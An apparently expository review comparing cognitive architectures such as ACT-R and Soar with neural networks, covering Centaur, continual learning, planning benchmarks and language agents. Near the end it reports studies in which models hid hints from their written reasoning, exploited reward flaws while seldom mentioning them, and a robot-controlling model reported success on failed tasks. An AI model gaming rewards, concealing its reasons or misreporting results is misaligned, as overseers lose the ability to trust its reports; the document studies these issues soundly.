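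The first drafts often contained syntax errors, and some referred to buffers that do not exist. Ganeriwala and colleagues give error rates of 67% from ACT-R to Soar and 72% in the other direction, though 72% cannot be a share of six attempts. They also report that every translation succeeded after two rounds, but give averages of 2.5 rounds in one direction and 2.2 in the other. These numbers are so few and inconsistent that they support only the general conclusion that the drafts needed expert correction.

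Both versions of ChatGPT were also long out of date by the time the paper appeared, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. Translation will remain difficult for longer, because the architectures work differently. Soar, for example, opens substates automatically, while an ACT-R model needs explicit rules to do the same work. Counting requires little use of such mechanisms. The tests also checked the logic and the final count but not how long each step took, which most ACT-R models are supposed to predict.

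### Where Laird's group has gone next

In 2024 Wray, Kirk and Laird used language models to turn descriptions of problems into partly formal specifications that a cognitive architecture could start from. In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025), they applied ideas that recur in cognitive architectures to agents that run on language models.

Other researchers still use Soar for the reasoning and planning. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a simulated robot designed this way. A language model is supposed to translate people's sentences into symbols, supply common sense, and turn the agent's symbols back into sentences. People could then speak to the robot without the restricted English that Rosie requires. But when the paper appeared, the researchers had done little to connect the language model to this particular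 agent.

The most ambitious idea is to put a neural network inside the architecture. In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* (2023), Laird, Wray and colleagues suggest adding a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as one of Soar's memories. Unlike a language model, it would learn from the agent's own experience while the agent was running. It could learn to predict what usually happens next, including the effects of the agent's actions, which programmers currently have to describe by hand. The group would still have to show that a network can learn quickly enough from a single agent's experience.

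## Cognitive models against a trained network at predicting human choices

Neural networks also compete with cognitive models at predicting what people do in experiments. The best-known example is Centaur, a language model trained on the choices of more than 60,000 people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a step towards the unified theory that Newell had called for. Centaur beat existing cognitive models in nearly every comparison, but none of those models was built in ACT-R or Soar.

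### From transcripts to predictions

Binz and colleagues first assembled a data set called Psych-101 from 160 experiments. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in tasks such as picking between slot machines, remembering letters and predicting the weather from cards. The researchers rewrote each person's session as a plain English transcript that starts with the instructions and then lists, trial by trial, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they won.

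The trained network started as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Training left those weights unchanged and adjusted only about 105 million added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Its only objective was to reduce errors in predicting people's responses. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

To predict a choice, Centaur takes the transcript up to that choice and assigns a probability to each possible response. The transcript includes all the person's earlier choices, and much of the later criticism concerns how Centaur uses them.

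### Scoring a prediction

The measure is the negative log-likelihood per response. For each choice, the researchers take the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, compute its natural logarithm, and reverse the sign. They then average the results over all choices, and lower scores are better.

Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines three times, and a model gives their choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. These choices score 0.22, 0.36 and 0.92, an average of 0.50. A model that always guessed 50–50 would score 0.69. Confident mistakes worsen the average sharply, since a choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6.

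Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tried it on experiments that were not in the training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
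| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because some tasks offer more possible answers than others. In the top row, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.64, and the cognitive models about 0.57. The gap is modest for a single response, but Centaur predicted choices better in all but one of the 32 groups of experiments that had a cognitive model for comparison.

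The large gap in the third row is harder to interpret. The cognitive model used parameters from a task with two slot machines to predict choices in a task with three options, where guessing would score 1.10. The parameters clearly transferred badly, but the same theory might do much better with parameters fitted to the new task. Centaur also had an advantage because its training data included tasks with more than three options.

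Nobody built a competing cognitive model for the logic problems, so that row shows only that the training helped. Centaur also scored better than Llama on six other kinds of task, including moral decisions and economic games, although the difference in one of them could easily have been due to chance.

Predicting the next choice is easier than producing a whole session, because each prediction starts from the person's actual choices so far. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur continue from its own choices. On a slot-machine task it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) compared Centaur's predictions with the behaviour it generates and concluded that the model is not yet a reliable substitute for human participants.

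In one study, Centaur predicted how other players would act in economic games. It was correct 64% of the time for human players and 35% for artificial ones, and human participants had shown a similar difference. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives Centaur's accuracy as up to 64% across a series of experiments, but that figure comes from this study alone.

### The models Centaur beat

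Binz and colleagues count 14 rival models. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, list 13 by name:

- For choices between gambles, products or delayed rewards: prospect theory, hyperbolic discounting, a weighted-additive model and a decision-updated reference point model.
- For learning from rewards: Rescorla–Wagner, a dual-systems model, multitask reinforcement learning and GP-UCB, which favours options whose payoff is still uncertain.
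- For categories and similarity: the generalized context model and an odd-one-out model.
- For other tasks: linear regression, a lookup table and a "rational model".

The dual-systems model is one such rival, built for the task whose cover story the researchers changed. A player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a different planet but sometimes goes to the other one. On the planet, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure. Suppose a spaceship reaches planet M 70% of the time and planet S 30%, and the best alien gives treasure 80% of the time on M and 40% on S. That spaceship is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.68, and the other, with the odds of reaching each planet reversed, is worth 0.52. The model mixes these values with a simpler estimate, based on how well each spaceship has recently led to treasure, and adds a tendency to repeat the last choice. It has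 five fitted parameters, each of which a psychologist can interpret.

None of the models compared with Centaur is an ACT-R or Soar model. Orr and colleagues, several of whom work on ACT-R or the Common Model, including Christian Lebiere and Andrea Stocco, consider this a serious omission. Some of the models share ideas with ACT-R. The Rescorla–Wagner model, for example, moves an option's value towards the latest reward, much as ACT-R updates the utility of a rule. But none includes ACT-R's buffers, 50-millisecond cycle or competition between modules. Centaur's results therefore show that a trained network can predict choices better than small models built for single tasks, but not how it would compare with a cognitive architecture.

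It is hard to guess whether a cognitive model or a trained network would better predict human choices. ACT-R might do well on tasks where people have to remember something over a delay, but its modellers usually try to match average times and errors, and rarely one person's next key press. A modeller would also have to write rules for each task.

The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage because each used one set of parameters for everybody, so a cautious player and a reckless one got the same learning rate. Centaur could adjust to each person because the transcript included their earlier choices.

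### Response times without a clock

Centaur has no equivalent of ACT-R's retrieval times, so Binz and colleagues tested it on response times indirectly. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are more uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is 0.69 when two options are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a probability of 0.9. They used regression to relate entropy to nearly four million human response times. R² was 0.87 for Centaur, 0.77 for the cognitive models and 0.75 for Llama.

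These "conditional" R² values overstate how much entropy alone explains, because they also count variation that the regression attributes to differences between groups of responses, such as those from generally slow and generally fast people. The differences between the three models are more informative than the 0.87.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that entropy contains no information beyond the predicted choices, so the result restates how well Centaur predicts choices. They slightly overstate this by saying that a perfect model of choices would necessarily predict response times perfectly, since Hick's law is only approximate. But their main objection is right, and it matters for a comparison with ACT-R. In the fan experiments, people usually answer correctly in every condition, so their choices are nearly the same and only their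 response times differ. ACT-R can predict such differences, while entropy would probably miss most of them.

### What happens when the task is missing

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested what information Centaur uses by separating the task description from the record of earlier choices. They found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even without the task description, but did worse than those models on some other tasks when it had no record of earlier choices. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

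Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They changed the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J. Centaur mostly ignored it and again beat the cognitive models on all four.
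- They removed everything except the choices themselves. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The version with only the choices is the best evidence for this, because nothing else in the transcript could reveal the task. The other two versions are less convincing. A record of what someone saw, chose and won often makes the task fairly obvious. And someone who has plainly not been pressing J all the time is unlikely to start, so a model that predicts their choices well should ignore the false instruction.

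Centaur predicted significantly better with the intact transcript than with any of the altered ones, so it does use the context. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that the results shift the burden of proof to supporters of the wider programme but do not refute it.

Liu and Ding suspect overfitting, which usually means memorizing details of the training data that are useless elsewhere. That does not fit well with Centaur's success at predicting people who were not in its training data. People do tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model that exploits this is using a real pattern in their behavior. But most of these experiments were about something else, such as how people learn or weigh risks, and a model can score well overall while accounting for that poorly.

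Binz and colleagues' own paper contains evidence for the critics. In two experiments, they estimated a noise ceiling, a limit on how well a model can predict people who do not always answer the same question the same way. Centaur far exceeded this limit, which was possible only because it used the surrounding choices. When it had to predict each response separately, it only matched the cognitive models and reached about half the estimated ceiling.

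### Is prediction enough?

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur "isn't even wrong" as a theory of the mind, because a theory has to propose mechanisms and rule something out, and Centaur does neither. ACT-R could not describe people whose memories grew stronger the longer they went unused, but the same training procedure could easily produce a Centaur for such people. If Centaur's predictions had failed, it would also be unclear whether to blame the data, the training method or some of the 70 billion weights.

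This is a version of the objection that a good fit is easy to achieve, and it applies better to the training procedure than to the finished model. Once trained, Centaur made definite predictions about new people and new tasks that could have been wrong. Failed predictions cause some of the same trouble for architectures, as when the ACT-R model of multitasking failed in the scanner, but a researcher can at least identify the suspect rules, replace them and test again, while Centaur has no comparable part to replace.

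Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple manipulations or absurd instructions. For example, people can hold only a few items in mind, but Centaur has the whole transcript available, with no decay. Its weights are also fixed after training, so it cannot retain anything from one session to the next.

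Binz and colleagues claimed that Centaur satisfies most of the dozen criteria Newell set for a theory of the mind, including acting in real time, learning from the environment and using language. Orr and colleagues reassessed Centaur against the same criteria and found that it clearly met only three. The two groups disagree partly about whether to judge the finished Centaur or the kind of network it is built from, which can learn a great deal during training.

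Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people playing variants of the spaceship game better than Llama's did. But it predicted the left motor cortex best, perhaps because the players pressed keys with their right hands and Centaur is good at predicting key presses. The researchers also fitted a separate regression for each person and brain region. Orr and colleagues point out that this method can show that Centaur contains useful information about the task, but not that it processes the information as the brain does.

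Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that ordinary language models can predict people's choices nearly as well as Centaur. Given retrieved information about the spaceship task, five models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur (lower is better). But that information included rewards from the current trial, which a player learns only after choosing. The two models the researchers retested without those rewards scored 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than guessing. The experiment therefore does little to weaken Centaur's result.

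### A readable model with Centaur's help

Binz and colleagues write that the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory, and their paper includes a case study of how this might work. People chose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had rated each product positive or negative.

The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties.
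2. They turned this into a formal model and compared it with Centaur on the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each fitted parameter. Lower is better. The model scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.
3. They looked at the ten choices that Centaur predicted much better than the model did. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a better expert.
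4. They replaced the strict tie-break with a blend of the two rules. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

The blended model gives the four experts these weights:

*σ* × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − *σ*) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

Suppose the best and worst of four experts like product A, and all except the best like product B. B then has three positive ratings and A has two. If *σ* is 0.9, the experts' weights, from best to worst, are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, so A scores 1.21 and B scores 1.09. The model's weighted scores slightly favour A, which people also preferred.

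This is a good answer to the charge that prediction cannot help explanation. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find which errors were worth studying, and they produced a formula that anyone can read. They are less convincing when they conclude that people combine two rules of thumb instead of adding up weighted ratings, because their final model also adds up weighted ratings. It blends two lists of weights into a single list, whose weights fall more steeply than the experts' accuracy does. They also designed the model after inspecting some of the responses it had to explain, so it needs a test on new people.

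In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, designed experiments and proposed theories, and Centaur simulated 25 participants for each experiment. The study then tested the theories on ten human experiments that were not used in the search, and reports that theories from simulated data can generalize to people. If this result holds more widely, Centaur could be useful for finding theories even though it is not itself a theory. Researchers would still need human data to check whether a theory describes people or only Centaur.

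### Newer comparisons

The Centaur team's later work addresses part of Liu and Ding's criticism. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks that were new to it, Centaur was better aligned with people's responses by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This makes it unlikely that Centaur only memorized particular experiments, but it doesn't settle how much Centaur relies on earlier choices, which are still in the transcripts. Jian-Qiao Zhu, one of the critics who raised that problem, is a co-author of the new paper.

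The same study found that the usual training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. The loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The researchers suggest that this training replaces human biases with correct answers.

Cognitive models did much better in a test by Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*. It includes Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur with 8 billion weights, and compares it with a reference chosen for each task. The reference predicted people better on eight of nine tasks. Five of them are below, with lower scores again better:

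| Task | Guessing | Minitaur | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two slot machines | 0.693 | 0.409 | 0.400 |
| Sorting cards by a rule that changes | 1.386 | 1.344 | 0.840 |
| Judging a quantity from several cues | 2.197 | 1.984 | 2.029 |
| Choosing between options with several attributes | 0.693 | 0.722 | 0.192 |
| Deciding what to reveal before picking a route | 1.634 | 2.125 | 1.367 |

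On the slot machines, the reference was a Rescorla–Wagner model fitted to only 25 people, while Minitaur had trained on other participants from the same experiment. A simple model can apparently compete with a trained network if it suits the task. The table is weaker evidence about the full Centaur, because Minitaur performs worse on unfamiliar experiments than Centaur does, and some of the reference models did not have to predict new people.

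Hou also measured how fast the models run, but the study does not test them on human response times. No study seems to have compared Centaur and ACT-R directly yet. Such a study would have to score both on the same people's choices and on how long each choice took. Some of ACT-R's best results, such as those on dialing a phone while driving, would be hard to include because a text transcript leaves out most of what happens during the task.

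## What networks were said to lack, and how they do now

Centaur keeps nothing from one session to the next, while a Soar agent can store a fact as soon as it learns it. Critics have long said that neural networks lack abilities like this, which designers built into cognitive architectures. Five of these abilities bear directly on general intelligence: keeping a new fact without losing old ones, applying a rule to unfamiliar symbols, planning many steps ahead, learning a new game quickly, and keeping an accurate record of one's reasons.

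Much of this criticism dates from when networks were small and each learned a single task. Language models do far better, but how much better often depends on whether they must answer from their weights alone or can also use a prompt, their own written reasoning, or notes that a program stores and retrieves for them.

### New facts in old weights

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition problems in which one of the numbers is 1, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 problems with a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of the new problems, the network got only 20% of the old ones right. That fell to 1% after ten rounds and to zero after 15. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first list, but they forget it gradually.

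This "catastrophic interference" happens because all the facts share the same weights. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight of 0.5 and adds the results. For the inputs 1 and 1, it correctly produces 1. Training it to produce 0 for the inputs 1 and 0 pushes the first weight down to 0 but leaves the second unchanged, because the second input was 0. The network now gets the new example right but produces 0.5 instead of 1 for the old one.

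Soar and ACT-R keep each fact as a separate item, so storing one does not alter the others. Facts can still interfere with each other, as in the fan experiments. Soar's builders have even worked on making agents forget. Soar's *Publications* page lists two papers on the subject from 2012, one about preserving an agent's competence while it forgets.

French's review also cites researchers who found that interference disappeared if a network had first trained on a random sample from a regular domain, because new examples then resembled what it had already learned. By that reasoning, a language model trained on a large part of the internet should be able to learn another fact with little interference.

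It often does not. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, a small language model, one at a time by changing its weights. One fact was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when it cools below −10 °C. Some test questions asked for the fact itself. Others required the model to use it, for example to work out that a zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen.

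The result depended heavily on the training text. After training repeatedly on the same statement of each fact in two formats, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts. After training on 24 different examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%. The original model, given the relevant fact in its prompt, scored 91% by a more lenient standard.

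O'Neill and colleagues then taught the model one fact followed by ten others, and varied the two parts of the training separately. The table shows how often the model could still use the first fact correctly.

| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained the first fact depended heavily on the training on later facts, while how it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Teaching an important fact carefully therefore does not help protect it if the later training is narrow.

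The model had also forgotten less than its answers suggest. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. Learning had raised the probability the model assigned to the original statement, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. Similarly, small networks in the 1990s could sometimes relearn apparently lost material very quickly.

Another approach is to change fewer weights. French had earlier proposed making each pattern activate only a few units, so that patterns overlap less. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a related idea in a language model with a built-in table of a million memory slots, of which it consults only a few for each word. For each new fact, their method works as follows:

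1. It counts how often the model consults each slot while processing the fact.
2. It compares these counts with 1,000 batches of ordinary text. A slot's score is its share of the counts multiplied by log(1,001 / (*n* + 1)), where *n* is the number of batches in which the model used the slot.
3. It changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

If the model uses a slot in every batch of ordinary text, the logarithm is 0, so the score is 0 too. Training therefore doesn't change that slot, however often the model uses it for the new fact.

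After the model had learned 1,000 trivia facts this way, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%. Ordinary training of all the weights cut the score by 89%, and LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, cut it by 71%. This is a big improvement, but the model had only 1.3 billion weights, and the method needs a network with memory slots. Lin and colleagues also tested for damage to what the model knew beforehand, not for loss of recently taught facts. When O'Neill and colleagues made successive LoRA updates overlap less, accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was only slightly higher, at 46.7% instead of 44.4%.

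A simpler remedy is to mix old data into the new training data. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of old data substantially reduces forgetting. Lin and colleagues object that a model that keeps learning would have to retrain on more and more old data.

None of these results shows a network storing a fact in its weights after a single exposure, so the gap remains, though it is narrower than in 1989. O'Neill and colleagues had another language model write the 24 examples, and Lin and colleagues filled each training step with 64 versions of the same sentence.

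### Notes outside the weights

A language agent can avoid the problem by saving the fact as text instead of changing its weights. New notes do not damage old ones, but the agent has to find the right note and act on it.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this with Mistral Large, a language model, on tasks that required knowledge it lacked. The model succeeded 6.4% of the time without a memory, 10.3% with a memory built from experience, and 17.0% with one built from instruction. Its success rate rose to 28.9% when it used a memory built by another model, Sonnet, so the memory's content mattered a great deal.

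Even when the agent kept its notes, it sometimes failed at a task it had just solved. With a memory built from experience, it solved the task again on the next attempt 88% of the time. With instruction the figure was 65%, though the size of the difference is uncertain. A Soar agent that has learned a rule from solving a problem can normally solve the identical problem again. I think notes have closed the gap for single facts but not for newly learned procedures.

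### Old rules, new words

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks were the wrong kind of system to explain thought. They started by observing that people who have one mental ability also have closely related ones. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity.

People who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", an ability Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. A symbol system explains it easily, because both sentences contain the same parts in a different arrangement, and a rule about loving applies to any two people in either order. A network could learn to handle one sentence without the other, so its design doesn't explain why people can understand both. Its builders could make it represent the parts and their arrangement, but Fodor and Pylyshyn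 argued that it would then explain systematicity only because it had become a symbol system running on a network.

Symbol systems do not quite provide the guarantee that the argument requires either. A Soar programmer can write rules that mention block A by name, and chunking may then produce rules that are useless for block D. The argument's suggestion that trained networks will fail on new combinations is more testable, and for about thirty years a good deal of evidence supported it.

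In a 1998 example, Gary Marcus trained networks to copy binary numbers but used only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave them an odd number, they still put a 0 at the end. Most people who saw the same examples would guess that the rule was to copy. The networks could not learn to copy the last digit because training changes each weight in proportion to its input. The last input was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed.

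In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found a similar weakness in more powerful networks. The networks learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. They also learned "jump", but only by itself, and they got about 1% of new commands such as "jump twice" right.

Lake and Baroni later changed the training, giving a network a long series of small artificial tasks in which the same words changed meaning from task to task, so it had to work out each meaning from a few examples. In 2023 they reported that it handled new combinations about as well as people did but failed completely when it had to produce longer sequences than it had seen in training. Denny Zhou and colleagues had already overcome that limit in 2022 with a version of GPT-3. They gave it 14 worked examples and had it break each command into simpler ones. It got at least 99% of the long commands right,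 although the researchers had supplied the strategy.

In these successes, the new words or rules were in the input. O'Neill and colleagues tested a new word that Qwen3 had to recall from its weights. After training on repeated statements, the model could often state the fact about zorvathine but not apply it. The share of answers that contained the relevant fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. With varied examples, the difference shrank to 3 or 4 points. Even examples that only reworded the fact, without showing how to use it, reduced the difference from 27.4 points to 5.4.

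Training can therefore give networks much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they lacked, but not reliably from one narrow example. A Soar rule with variables, by contrast, works for a new block immediately.

### Plans under misleading names

Planning tests show how much a model relies on familiar words. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes problems with toy blocks like the one the Soar agent solved. Another version presents the same problems with misleading names, such as "attack" or "feast" for a move.

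Consistently renaming the symbols in a problem doesn't affect Soar, because its matching depends only on whether two symbols are the same. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary blocks problems but almost none of the renamed ones, apparently because it relied on text about blocks in its training data.

OpenAI then trained o1-preview, released in September 2024, to write long reasoning before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones, and about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves.

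By late 2025, GPT-5 could solve about as many problems from a planning competition as LAMA, a good and well-known planning program, in tests by Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp. Meaningless names in the problems still lowered its score, but less than they had lowered the scores of earlier models. The gap has therefore closed on a fair range of planning problems, and newer models are probably even better. A conventional planner keeps one advantage, because it checks every step against the rules of the problem, but a language agent can get the same protection by running a checking program on its plans.

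Tests can underestimate how far a model can plan. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, once it had roughly ten discs. The models had to write out every move, and *n* discs take 2^*n* − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. Critics pointed out that limits on answer length explained part of the failure, and that some river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution. An agent that can run code can solve the Tower of Hanoi with a short program.

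In a physical setting, an agent also has to notice when a step fails. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated robot in a two-room household. The robot had to put objects on shelves or swap two objects. The model could call tools to look around, move, grab and place. It could also write in a scratchpad and search its reports on earlier tasks.

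The robot could complete structured tasks and adapt its plans, but the model sometimes reported success when the task had failed, and sometimes did not acknowledge or complete tasks that came in sequence. Part of the problem may be that no separate program updated a description of the room after each action, so the model had to track the changes itself. A Soar agent's rules can test the goal against fresh input in every cycle. Developers could easily add such a test to a language agent, so I don't think this failure reveals much about what language models can plan.

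### Learning a game quickly

In 2022 James Boggs, who built the Soar agent for the "WOW" exercise, was starting work on a single agent to learn Atari games. Laird expected Soar to learn them orders of magnitude faster than networks that rely purely on reinforcement learning. The agent would start with general knowledge about two-dimensional games, take simple instructions for each new one, and learn to predict the effects of its actions. An earlier Soar agent had used mental images to predict collisions in a video game, which helped it learn from reward.

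There is little public evidence of how the project turned out. Soar's publication list includes Boggs's 2025 dissertation, *Deliberate Visual-Symbolic Reasoning in a Cognitive Architecture*, and an article on combining vision with symbols. No title on the list since 2022 mentions Atari, and it is impossible to tell from the titles whether the agent ever learned to play.

Networks had meanwhile begun to learn from much less practice. The network that DeepMind published in 2015 trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The human players it competed with had practised for about two hours. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which trained on about two hours of each game and scored slightly above the human level in the median game. It learns to predict the results of its moves and uses those predictions to look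 ahead.

EfficientZero needed about 500 times less play than the 2015 network, so networks had already made the kind of improvement Laird was hoping to see from Soar. Two hours is still slow compared with people, who usually grasp such a game within minutes. They recognize ladders, keys and enemies, while EfficientZero starts each game without that knowledge.

Language models that can process images have trouble turning what they see into precise actions. *See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) tested three of them on Atari games and two kinds of simulated three-dimensional environment, sometimes with only the picture and sometimes with a symbolic description of the scene as well. All three did better when the symbols were accurate. This gives some support to Soar's design, in which rules work on such a description. But Soar leaves the harder part of the problem unsolved, because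 someone has to supply its perceptual categories.

ARC-AGI-3 is a closer test of learning from few trials. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The best entry in a 2025 preview competition scored about 13%, using a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. That result is too old to show how late-2026 models would do.

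I found no direct comparison of Soar or ACT-R with a current language model on games or any of the other four abilities. *A Comparison of the Performance of Neural Q-learning and Soar-RL* (Bell, 2011) used a task based on the block-design part of a children's intelligence test, but networks have changed too much since then for its results to settle the question now.

Without a direct comparison, the case for the architectures is weaker than it may appear. A mechanism for planning or storing facts does not guarantee good results on unfamiliar tasks. Laird himself warns that researchers tend to treat several examples of a capability as proof that it works for every task an agent might encounter.

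### A true record of reasons

When a Soar agent moves block C to the table, its trace can show which facts the rules matched, which operators they proposed and which preferences they added. Those rules produced the move, so the trace must describe the process that took place. Such traces are probably the clearest advantage that cognitive architectures still have over neural networks.

If learned numbers decided between two operators, the trace shows those numbers but not the experiences that produced them. A trace can also be longer than most people would want to check. The handwritten rules for the water jug puzzles, for example, needed thousands of decision cycles on average.

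Formal verification can cover everything an agent could do, whereas a trace covers only what it did on one occasion. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2025) use a simple agent as one of their examples. It eats if it is hungry and drinks if it is thirsty, and it eats first if it is both. The agent always stops, because there are only four combinations of hunger and thirst, and it needs two actions when it is both hungry and thirsty and at most one otherwise.

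Larger models have far too many states to check by hand. Ganeriwala and colleagues therefore translated the ACT-R and Soar versions of this agent, a fan experiment and a water jug puzzle into a form that the verification program nuXmv can process. They note that the ACT-R model of the water jug puzzle may loop, a kind of fault that nuXmv could find.

But they made the translations by hand and did not run the automated verification. They also left out chunking, utility learning and the randomness in ACT-R's retrievals, which are among the hardest parts to predict. The study therefore shows that small, simplified models can be translated, but it did not verify a learning agent.

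Ganeriwala and colleagues describe a method by Langenfeld and colleagues that translates ACT-R models into timed automata and searches them for defects such as deadlocks. They also describe a 2025 system that automatically translates Soar agents, including their reinforcement learning, for nuXmv. A 2026 paper listed among Soar's publications presents a translation from Soar to PRISM, a program for verifying systems that involve chance. A language model has no comparable list of rules to translate.

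A language model can write out its reasoning, but the text may leave out what determined the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a note claiming to give the correct option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

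The researchers also trained models in environments where a flaw let them earn reward without doing the task properly. The models learned to exploit the flaw in nearly every case, but in most environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Written reasoning may be more reliable when a model needs it to solve the problem. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that it is harder for a model to hide its intentions when the task is too difficult to do without writing down the steps. A multiple-choice question with a hint is easy to answer without them, so Chen and colleagues' percentages may not apply to every kind of task. But as models become able to do more without writing, hiding their intentions should become easier.

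A language agent's external records help with only part of this. In Shaji and colleagues' robot, a log of tool calls records what the agent tried to do and how the simulator responded. The agent's own report could still be wrong about whether it had succeeded. A developer can reconstruct the agent's actions from the log, but has no equally dependable record of why the model chose them.

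## Language agents that borrow memory and control from the architectures

A language agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with memory, tools and control code. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding program has to store whatever the agent needs to remember. It also has to decide when to call the model again. Newell and Anderson had to settle similar questions about memory and control. In 2023 Sumers and colleagues suggested that agent builders reuse Newell and Anderson's answers, and proposed a framework called CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents).

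CoALA describes an agent by its memories, its actions and its decision loop. The memories have the same names as Soar's, and episodic and semantic memory also have the same roles. Working memory is a set of variables that the program keeps between calls to the language model. Procedural memory consists of the agent's code and the model's weights.

External actions affect the world or other people, for example by moving a robot or sending a message. There are three kinds of internal action. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, learning writes to it, and reasoning uses the language model to add something new to working memory.

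Sumers and colleagues used these terms to classify existing agents. SayCan, a robot that fetches things in a kitchen, chooses among 551 fixed skills and has no internal actions. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, has all three kinds of internal action. It writes code for a new skill, tries it out, and saves it in a library if it works.

### One step of an agent

Sumers and colleagues give the example of an online shop's assistant. Suppose a customer asks it for a warmer version of the jacket they bought last winter. One cycle could go like this:

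1. The program puts the request into working memory.
2. It searches episodic memory for the customer's purchases and finds a rain jacket in size M. It then searches semantic memory, which holds the shop's catalogue, for insulated jackets.
3. The program builds a prompt from these results, and the language model proposes three jackets.
4. In a second call, the language model scores each proposal. One jacket is not available in size M, so it gets a low score.
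5. The program selects the jacket with the highest score and shows it to the customer.

The customer's reply starts the next cycle. In a later cycle, the agent might choose a learning action and record which jacket the customer bought.

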